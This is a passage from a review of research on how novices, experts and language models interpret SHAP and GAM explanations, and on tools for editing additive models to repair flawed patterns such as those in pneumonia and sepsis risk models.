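The sorting also makes some findings circular. For example, Naqvi and colleagues report that experts describe their work in practical terms while novices use textbook language, but the researchers had decided who was an expert partly by how people described their work. Participants' actions in the notebook are better evidence.

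### An hour with the Titanic data

The notebook contained data on Titanic passengers and a boosted-tree model that predicted who survived from features such as ticket class, sex and age. The SHAP plots were the same kinds as in the 2020 study. A further table compared one passenger with similar passengers for whom the model predicted the opposite outcome.

Participants explored the notebook while thinking aloud, and could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions with the notebook still open. Sessions lasted 68 minutes on average.

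| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in answers, 1 to 7 | 5.95 | 6.1 |
| Share of session spent on SHAP plots | 31.6% | 32.1% |
| Share spent on the SHAP tutorial | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| Share spent reviewing the dataset | 2.7% | 3.6% |

The novices led by less than one question out of ten. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from an 8-point lead for experts to a 21-point lead for novices, so the two groups may well be equally good at these questions. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores more to different ways of working than to ability.

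Experts reviewed the dataset for only roughly 40 seconds longer than novices. Both groups spent about two minutes on it, compared with more than 20 minutes on the SHAP plots.

### What each group trusted

Novices relied mostly on the plots. They read each one closely, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to the plots before answering. They also made up explanations to fit what they saw. One suggested that passengers with expensive tickets survived more often because they had safer surroundings and more boats.

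Many novices took SHAP's explanations as facts about the passengers and did not check them against anything else. P6 remembered an earlier plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, and decided that the prediction for one passenger agreed with this. But women on the Titanic survived far more often than men, and another novice, P16, read the plots as showing this. P6 had probably misread or misremembered the earlier plot, and then approved a prediction on that basis. Counting survivors by sex would have shown P6 the mistake.

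Experts usually began with the purpose of the data and a guess about what mattered. They looked at one SHAP plot of each kind, skimmed the rest, and used the plots to test ideas they already had. Several preferred to write their own code. P15 said of the SHAP age plot, "I would just plot the age distribution." In the census data with the planted defect, plotting that distribution would have shown the surplus of 38-year-olds.

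Experts also questioned what the numbers meant. P19 could not tell whether a value of −0.86 was a slope, even after reading the tutorial. It was not a slope, because a SHAP value compares a case with the average rather than giving the change per unit of a feature. If the plot used log-odds, as is usual for such models, −0.86 would lower a 50% chance of survival to about 30%.

This scepticism did not always help. Some plots showed signs that the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers, learning their peculiarities as if they were general patterns. Several experts distrusted SHAP because of this, and only two recognised that the problem was in the data or the model. In the 2020 survey, people had made the opposite mistake, losing confidence in the model when the researchers had scrambled only the explanations.

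Experts could also trust their own first impressions too much. After a while, many felt they understood enough and stopped consulting the plots. Participant P20 described looking at explanations and trying to "justify it against my intuition". Naqvi and colleagues write that novices' openness led them to raise unusual cases that experts overlooked, but they do not count how often this happened.

A background in AI doesn't seem to protect people from trusting too readily. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) found unwarranted faith among people with and without such a background.

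### Exploring a model and checking it

The ten questions tested whether people could read the data, the model and the plots, for example by asking which features mattered most, what a colour represented, or how a small change would affect a prediction. The paper and its appendix describe no planted defect. Someone who believes everything in a plot can get full marks if the plot represents the model correctly, so the novices' trust may have helped their scores.

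The questions closest to error detection were about passengers whom the model had misclassified, but participants were told that the prediction was wrong and only had to identify the likely reason. Other questions covered signs of bias or overfitting, but the paper gives no separate scores for them. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) also compared novices and experts using SHAP and other explanations, but its aim was to measure usability and satisfaction.

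Exploring a model means using its explanations to learn what it does, while checking it means comparing what it does with something that could show it to be wrong, such as knowledge of how the records came about. At the bank whose software stores a blank income as 0, someone exploring the income curve might conclude that applicants with no income are low-risk and suppose that their families support them. Someone checking the curve would first write down that risk should fall as income rises, then notice that the dip at 0 contradicts this and look at the rows where income is 0.

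Experts' habits are closer to checking, because they form an expectation before they see the plot. That expectation can still be wrong, and an expert who dismisses every surprising curve would dismiss real faults along with false alarms. Testing a plot against the model's training table, as P8 did in the 2020 notebook study, doesn't help if the fault is in that table. Naqvi and colleagues provide good evidence that people approach SHAP in both ways, but no evidence on which way catches more errors.

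### Ten bank data scientists and a spike at 78 months

A smaller study did plant defects. *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapted the 2020 notebook study for ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING. Five used SHAP and five used a GAM. The models predicted which applicants for loans secured on their homes would repay.

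Baghele imitated missing values by setting the average age of credit accounts to 78 months, the mean for the whole table, for 10% of the applicants who repaid. As in the 2020 study, each question about a defect named the affected column, and participants could get credit for only voicing a suspicion.

| Problem | Noticed in 2020 | Noticed at ING |
|---|---|---|
| Values filled in with the average | 4 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
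| Duplicate categories | 1 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Redundant features | 3 of 11 | 2 of 10 |
| Arbitrary bins | 3 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Outliers | – | 1 of 10 |
| Too few cases to debug from | 8 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

Nearly everyone at ING noticed the spike, but they did no better than the 2020 participants on the other defects. They may have noticed it because 78 months means nothing in particular to most people, whereas it is easy to invent a reason why 38-year-olds earn well. Baghele also suspected that more familiar features would have led to more misuse of the tools. The spike may also have been larger than the one at age 38, because an average in months can take many more values than an age in years, so there were probably fewer genuine cases at 78 to dilute the altered ones.

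Participants who noticed the spike did not always investigate it. One participant with GAM plots said, "The jump is interesting, though. Why does that jump happen at that peak?" The same person gave the maximum rating of 7 for both understanding the explanation and finding it reasonable. Another asked whether the two redundant columns were really different, then went on to explain their effects differently. Baghele found that five of the ten participants spotted a problem and left it like this.

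A participant using SHAP proposed removing the rows around the spike and retraining the model. This would show how much the spike contributed to the feature's importance, though finding the spike's cause would require looking at the rows before deleting them.

On average, participants rated their likelihood of deploying the model at 2.85 out of 7. Their reasons included low accuracy, missing information about correlations and explanations they did not understand, so the low rating doesn't show that they had found the defects. The sessions lasted about an hour, and one researcher did all the analysis. The published counts combine SHAP and the GAM, so they don't show which was more useful.

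### Settling for a good-enough reading

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues offer bounded rationality as an explanation for why people stop at a first reading. This is the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people make reasonable decisions within the limits of their information, time and mental capacity. One result is satisficing, or accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

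Satisficing is often sensible. If tracing one curve back to the original records takes ten minutes, doing so for all 14 features in the census table takes more than two hours, and most of the curves will be fine. The danger is that a reader who accepts any plausible explanation will stop before asking where the data came from.

The researchers designed their 2024 experiment to test this account. Each question had one accurate answer, one plainly wrong answer and three plausible answers. One plausible answer was also correct, one matched whatever stood out in the plot, and one matched a common belief about income.

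For one question, participants saw the breakdown of a prediction and had to say what the model had predicted. Suppose the constant is −1.2, four features add 0.6 each and another subtracts 0.5. The sum is 0.7 in log-odds, or a 67% chance of a high income. A participant who looked only at the longest bar, the constant, would wrongly answer that a low income was more likely because of the constant. One who relied on a common belief might choose a low income because the person had never married.

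### Interactive dashboards as a remedy

The researchers expected ready-made plots to encourage satisficing and hoped interactive tools would prevent it, so they gave one group a Microsoft dashboard with a GAM and another a Google dashboard with SHAP. Users of these dashboards can change a person's age or occupation and see how the prediction changes, or find a similar person with the opposite prediction. The researchers predicted that dashboard users would spend more time, use less mental effort, and answer more accurately than people without a tool.

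| Group | Mental effort, 1 to 7 | Accurate answer | Plausible answer | Plainly wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 4.2 | 55.2% | 39.2% | 5.6% |
| GAM plots | 3.3 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 10.0% |
| SHAP plots | 3.5 | 25.6% | 55.2% | 19.2% |
| Microsoft dashboard (GAM) | 4.5 | 24.5% | 60.9% | 14.5% |
| Google dashboard (SHAP) | 4.7 | 18.3% | 65.2% | 16.5% |
| Random guessing | – | 20% | 60% | 20% |

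None of these predictions came true. Dashboard users answered the questions in three to five minutes, about as quickly as people with ordinary plots, and no more accurately. They also found the work more tiring and used more than twice as many hints. One participant called the Google tool "extremely burdensome to navigate". Kaur, Conrad and colleagues conclude that both groups settled early, plot users because the task seemed easy and dashboard users because they were frustrated.

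Guessing could explain the large share of plausible answers, which weakens it as evidence for satisficing. Three of the five options were plausible, so guessing would produce 60%, and the four groups with tools together chose plausible answers 59.6% of the time. They chose the plainly wrong answer 15% of the time, less often than guessing would predict, but the SHAP group's answers are hard to distinguish from guesses. Better evidence for satisficing is that when people chose a plausible but wrong answer, it was mostly one that matched what stood out in the plot.

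People who had spent more hours with such tools chose the visually obvious wrong answer less often, but the measures of experience explained only about 9% of the variation. Experienced people could also fall back on what they already believed. One dashboard user said they relied mostly on common sense and could guess "even without looking at feature importance".

The experiment did not vary how much time people had or what they gained from a correct answer. Varying these would have tested more directly whether limited attention was the cause. The researchers recorded only the time people spent on the questions, because they found it hard to measure how long people had explored beforehand. They suggest that paying people enough for good performance might improve the results, and cite a maze experiment in which changing the rewards and the difficulty of the explanations reduced over-reliance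 on AI.

The Titanic participants had more time. They spent over 20 minutes on the SHAP plots while a researcher prompted them to think aloud. They answered about 77% of their questions correctly, compared with 42% in the 2024 SHAP group. The questions and data were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the extra time. But Naqvi and colleagues saw novices misread the more complex plots early in the session and become more accurate later.

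Kaur, Conrad and colleagues now favour tools that require a moderate amount of work from users, as the notebook did when it had no tool. Naqvi and colleagues suggest prompting novices to compare SHAP plots with the raw data, and having novices and experts record their interpretations separately before discussing them. Neither study tested these proposals.

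## Tools for inspecting and repairing additive models

A data scientist who notices an odd curve still has to find the cause and decide whether to change the curve. Since 2019, researchers have built an interactive display for GAMs, an editor that changes their curves, and software that passes the curves to a language model for comment. Caruana co-wrote the main papers on all three, so much of the evidence comes from people who helped develop the tools.

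### Gamut and the questions people ask of a model

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, first interviewed four senior machine-learning researchers and five practitioners. Talk slides by Drucker, Head and colleagues (2019), also titled *Gamut*, give the prompt: in a perfect world, what would you ask a model to help you interpret it and its predictions? For a model of house prices, the answers came down to six questions:

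- Why does this house cost that much?
- What is the difference between these two houses?
- What if I added a bedroom?
- Which homes are similar?
- Where is the model wrong?
- Which feature matters most?

Hohman and colleagues then built a display with three linked views. The first shows the curves, each above a histogram of the number of rows at each value. The second shows how the terms for one house add up to its predicted price, next to the same breakdown for another house. In their example, the model prices two houses at $190,606 and $188,620, but for different reasons. The quality rating adds $22,295 to the first and takes $14,340 off the second. The third view is the data table, which users can sort by the model's error.

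In the altered census data, the age histogram would have shown the surplus of 38-year-olds, although Gamut's smooth curves would have made the spike at that age less sharp.

To test Gamut, the researchers invited 200 randomly chosen data scientists at a large technology company and selected 12 of the 33 who replied. Half had one year of machine-learning experience and the rest had at least three. In a 90-minute session, each participant explored two models, one that predicted a quantity, such as a house price, and one that predicted a yes-or-no outcome, such as heart disease. They spent five minutes writing down what they expected of a model, then used Gamut to answer about ten prepared questions and their own.

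All 12 participants were able to answer the questions and wanted to use Gamut on their own data. Novices preferred explanations of single predictions, more experienced participants used the curves more often, and the most experienced moved easily between the two. Going by the experience bands in the slides, only two participants were in the most experienced group.

Hohman and colleagues describe no planted faults, so their study measured whether people could get answers from a model, not whether they could tell when it was wrong. Participants were "eager to rationalize explanations" before asking whether they were correct, even though they had written down their expectations beforehand. One participant with a PhD in statistics worried about correlated features and wanted the model to include interactions, which Gamut could not show.

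### Changing a curve

Gamut users could look at a curve but not alter it. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, an editor that runs in a web browser and works with models from InterpretML. They tried it on the pneumonia model, whose age curve drops after 100 to the level of patients about 30 years younger. The edit went as follows:

1. A researcher loaded the model with 5,000 patients from the training data and selected the part of the curve above age 100.
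2. The researcher clicked a tool that gives every selected bin the score of the bin at the left edge, so the curve stayed level instead of dropping.
3. The editor recalculated the model's accuracy, which fell by 0.0004.
4. A side panel showed that the edit affected 28 patients, a disproportionate share of them women.

Users can undo any edit, and the editor keeps a history with a note on each change. They must confirm every edit before saving the model.

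A 0.0004 drop in accuracy among 5,000 patients amounts to two patients. Both had survived, but the edited model predicted that they would die. Accuracy among the 28 affected patients therefore fell by 7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues point out that editing a few bins barely changes overall accuracy, and they recommend also checking accuracy within the selected group. Even then, the result can't be used to determine whether the edit was right, because the group is small and the patients' survival partly reflects the care they received.

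Other tools change the selected bins in different ways. Suppose that a curve should rise but has a bump in its second bin.

| Bin | Patients | Original score | Level with the left bin | Straight line | Never falling | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

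The "never falling" tool uses isotonic regression, which looks for new scores hₖ that minimize

Σₖ nₖ (hₖ − fₖ)², subject to h₁ ≤ h₂ ≤ h₃ ≤ …

where fₖ is the old score of bin k and nₖ is the number of patients in it. In the example, bins 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so both get their weighted average, (10 × 0.50 + 30 × 0.30) / 40 = 0.35. Bins that are already in order keep their scores, which makes this tool gentler than drawing a straight line.

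### Clinicians and data scientists as editors

Two physicians on the research team used GAM Changer on medical models. In the pneumonia model, the team removed the effect of asthma, levelled the risk curve after age 100 and smoothed a sudden rise in risk at age 87. The other model covered sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 26,564 children at a large hospital. A physician removed a peak in risk at a body temperature of 96°F, levelled a dip between 103 and 104°F and forced the curve to rise between 104 and 105.5°F. The physician feared that the model might fail to flag a child whose temperature fell in one of the dips, and that the child might die as a result.

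Medical knowledge also determined the choice of tool. The predicted risk fluctuated as children's breathing rates rose above normal for their age. The physician chose the "never falling" tool because it kept a plateau at moderately fast rates, which a straight line would have removed along with the fluctuations. Such rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably don't have sepsis.

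These edits are plausible but cannot be checked against the data. The sepsis model predicts whether a child received treatment for sepsis. Wang and colleagues suspect that doctors delayed treatment between 103 and 104°F to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. If so, the dip correctly described what doctors did, while the edited curve describes what they should do, which the data does not record. Lasko and colleagues objected to the pneumonia repair for a similar reason: the model predicted the wrong outcome to begin with. Wang and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the edited sepsis model. They wrote that a large hospital would adapt it for use, and they planned to monitor its performance there.

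They also tested the editor with seven data scientists recruited through InterpretML's online issue board. All seven had built GAMs at work, four of them in finance. In sessions of about an hour, the participants edited a model that predicted whether applicants would repay a loan. On average they rated the editor 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top mark for enjoyment.

The ratings are limited evidence about repair, because the researchers had supplied a list of recommended edits. One recommended edit was to raise the score for applicants with a low debt-to-income ratio. The model's score rose as this ratio went from 0% to 3%, levelled off, then fell once the ratio passed 8%, so the model rated people with almost no debt as worse risks than people with a little. Five of the seven participants thought this made sense, since someone without debt may have little experience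 of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because they felt a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another kept the rising trend, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

Nobody could score these edits as right or wrong because there was no agreed answer. Some participants also had reasons for editing that had little to do with accuracy. Lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and one participant said removing odd patterns makes those conversations easier. An edit made for that reason could remove a true pattern.

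Neither Hohman and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured whether users repaired models correctly. A researcher could measure this by planting a defect in the data. Kaur and colleagues, for example, recorded some people's ages as 38 but knew their real ages. A study with that defect could ask participants to repair the age curve, then compare the result with a curve trained on the original table.

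### How an edited pattern can return

One of the participants who raised the score for low debt argued that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would still account for inexperience with credit. That may be harmless here, but other features can also preserve an effect that a repair was meant to remove.

At the bank whose staff phone every customer who misses a payment, a missed payment seems to lower risk. If the table also records late fees, which almost the same customers paid, the model might split the pattern between the two terms, with −0.5 for a missed payment and −0.3 for a late fee. A customer whose other terms imply a 10% risk then gets a prediction of 4.8%. If an editor flattens the missed-payment term, the prediction rises only to 7.6%, because the late-fee term still lowers it. If the bank instead deletes the missed-payment column and retrains, the late-fee term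 may absorb nearly the whole −0.8, returning the prediction to about 4.8%.

GAM Changer's side panel could help here because it compares the selected rows with the whole table and lists the features that differ most. If someone selected customers with a missed payment, late fees would appear near the top. Wang and colleagues designed the panel mainly to show which groups an edit affects, and did not test whether users would then check the other curves.

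A pattern can also appear in a pair term. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict where the ground would slide sideways. Shallow groundwater makes sliding more likely, but the model's groundwater curve lowered the predicted risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres down. The pair term for groundwater and shaking also lowered it, with a score of −0.7 for strong shaking and water less than 1.2 metres down. Editing only the curve would have left the pair term in place, so Hsiao and colleagues edited both kinds of term.

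Hsiao and colleagues' edits lowered accuracy by 4–5%, far more than the pneumonia edit did. Only 21 training sites had water above 0.7 metres, and the ground had moved at just two of them. The researchers suspect that an unrecorded factor, such as soil type, protected the others. If so, the edited curve fits the physics better but will raise false alarms at sites with the same protective soil, and adding a soil column to the table would be a better repair.

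The division between curves and pair terms is partly a convention. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) explains that a feature's effect could move between its curve and its pair terms without changing any prediction. EBM software prevents this with purification, which assigns to the curve everything that one feature can explain alone. In a GAM without purification, an editor who flattens a curve may remove only an arbitrary part of the feature's effect.

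Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, let the other curves adjust to an edit. They start from the fact that many GAMs with different curves fit the same data almost equally well, and describe this set of good models approximately as

(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

Here ω is the list of bin heights across all the curves, ω_c is a central model, and the matrix Q describes how quickly the fit worsens as the heights change, separately or together. When a user edits a curve, the software checks whether the new model is still in the set and, if not, replaces it with a nearby model that is.

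Choosing from a set of models that fit the records about equally well suits faults that come from noise. If some of the models have a drop in risk after age 100 and others don't, the user can pick one without the drop and lose almost no accuracy. This approach is risky for a pattern like the one for asthma, which is real in the records but unsafe to use. A model has to fit the records well to stay in the set, so correlated features may take over the effect that the user removed. The user therefore has to know whether a pattern is noise before choosing this kind of tool.

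### Giving the curves to a language model

Reading dozens of curves takes time and background knowledge, so a language model might help. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and a GAM trained on the pneumonia data. An EBM's curve is a series of flat steps, so a list of intervals and scores describes it exactly. The list for age starts with a score of −0.467 for ages 18 to 50.5 and ends with 0.503 for ages 88.5 to 106, and it gives a 95% interval for each step. The researchers sent GPT-4 one curve at a time, asked it to look for anything abnormal, and then had it combine its notes into a ranked list of surprises.

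They simplified complicated curves before giving them to the language model, and simplifying can remove a fault. In the text version of the age curve, everyone over 88.5 has the same score, so there is no drop after 100. Either this version of the model never learned the drop or the simplification removed it.

GPT-4's list included several patterns worth investigating: impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein, and falls in risk at heart rates of 170 to 200 and at high levels of creatinine, a measure of kidney function. It gave sparse data or more aggressive treatment as possible explanations for the creatinine curve. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) report in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* that a clinician found this comment accurate and potentially useful.

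Other comments were weaker. GPT-4 called it counterintuitive that risk fell as blood pressure rose, but very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients, as Lengerich and colleagues note elsewhere in their paper. When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 converted the age score of 0.29 to a probability and answered 57.2%, which the researchers marked as correct. But 0.29 is only the contribution of age. Adding it to the log-odds of the patients' overall death rate, 10.86%, gives about 14%. GPT-4 mistook a score for a prediction, as did many of the data scientists surveyed by Kaur and colleagues.

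Bordt and colleagues measured the basic reading skills on 31 curves from several datasets.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the score at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also incorrectly labeled 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling, so it was wrong in 9 of the 20 cases where it gave that answer. Most of those nine curves nearly fit that label, but someone looking for faults needs to know about a small dip in an otherwise steady curve.

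### Memorised surprises

A language model may have been trained on papers about a dataset before it is shown the curves. The pneumonia data have never been public, but many published papers about them describe the asthma pattern. If GPT-4 had listed asthma as a surprise, it might have been repeating those papers. The published lists do not mention asthma, so recall of that pattern does not inflate the result. But the examples also provide no evidence that GPT-4 could catch the best-known fault in this model.

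A language model's training data can still lead it to report surprising effects that are not in the model being inspected. When Lengerich and colleagues told GPT-3.5 about a pneumonia model without supplying one, it invented five surprising effects, including lower mortality among smokers. GPT-4 replied that it could not see any graphs.

Bordt and colleagues inverted some curves to test whether GPT-4 reads the ones it is given. In a model of survival on the Titanic, they swapped the scores for men and women. GPT-4 reported that being male raised the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive. It also followed the reversed curves in a model of iris flowers, a dataset it had seen in training. These are two examples, and Bordt and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive.

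Neither paper reports how many of the flagged surprises were real faults or how many faults GPT-4 missed. Neither tests any repairs, since the comments end with advice to investigate further.

### Planted flaws and counted false alarms

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, reported those counts for a much stronger language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They used records from a large stroke trial to train two logistic regressions, two EBMs, two boosted-tree models and two neural networks. They then made three flawed copies of each model. One predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an implausible step in a curve. GPT-6 Astra could not identify these flaws from memorised papers, because a program had chosen them at random.

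GPT-6 Astra audited the models by running code that submitted invented patients and returned the model's predictions, without seeing any curves. It audited each of the 32 models three times, without knowing which ones had a planted flaw, and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. All three misses were on one logistic regression, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. It found every flaw in the EBMs, boosted trees and neural networks, so this kind of audit does not require a glass-box model.

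It also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang checked 1,089 of its reports against the audited models, requiring an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds.

| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 (40%) |
| Present, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 (38%) |
| Present only for some patients | 79 (7%) |
| Not found in the model | 164 (15%) |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real but minor. EBMs drew the most reports, 22.5 per run, because their curves consist of steps and the prompt had asked for abrupt steps. A reader would have to sort through all of these reports. The planted flaw came first in the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but the order is less helpful when nobody knows whether a model has a serious flaw. In 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra still listed at least one problem. The first problem listed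 passed the check in only six of those runs.

The test was easier than a real audit because the planted flaws were mostly large and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A short program that Liu and Yang wrote to detect those three kinds found all 24 flaws, using a list of known risk factors.

They also asked GPT-6 Astra to find relationships in the unaltered models that a doctor would not expect. Only 11% of the 601 it found held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. A surprising curve is much more likely to be noise than a discovery about patients, and someone who finds one should check it on new data before trusting it or trying to explain it.
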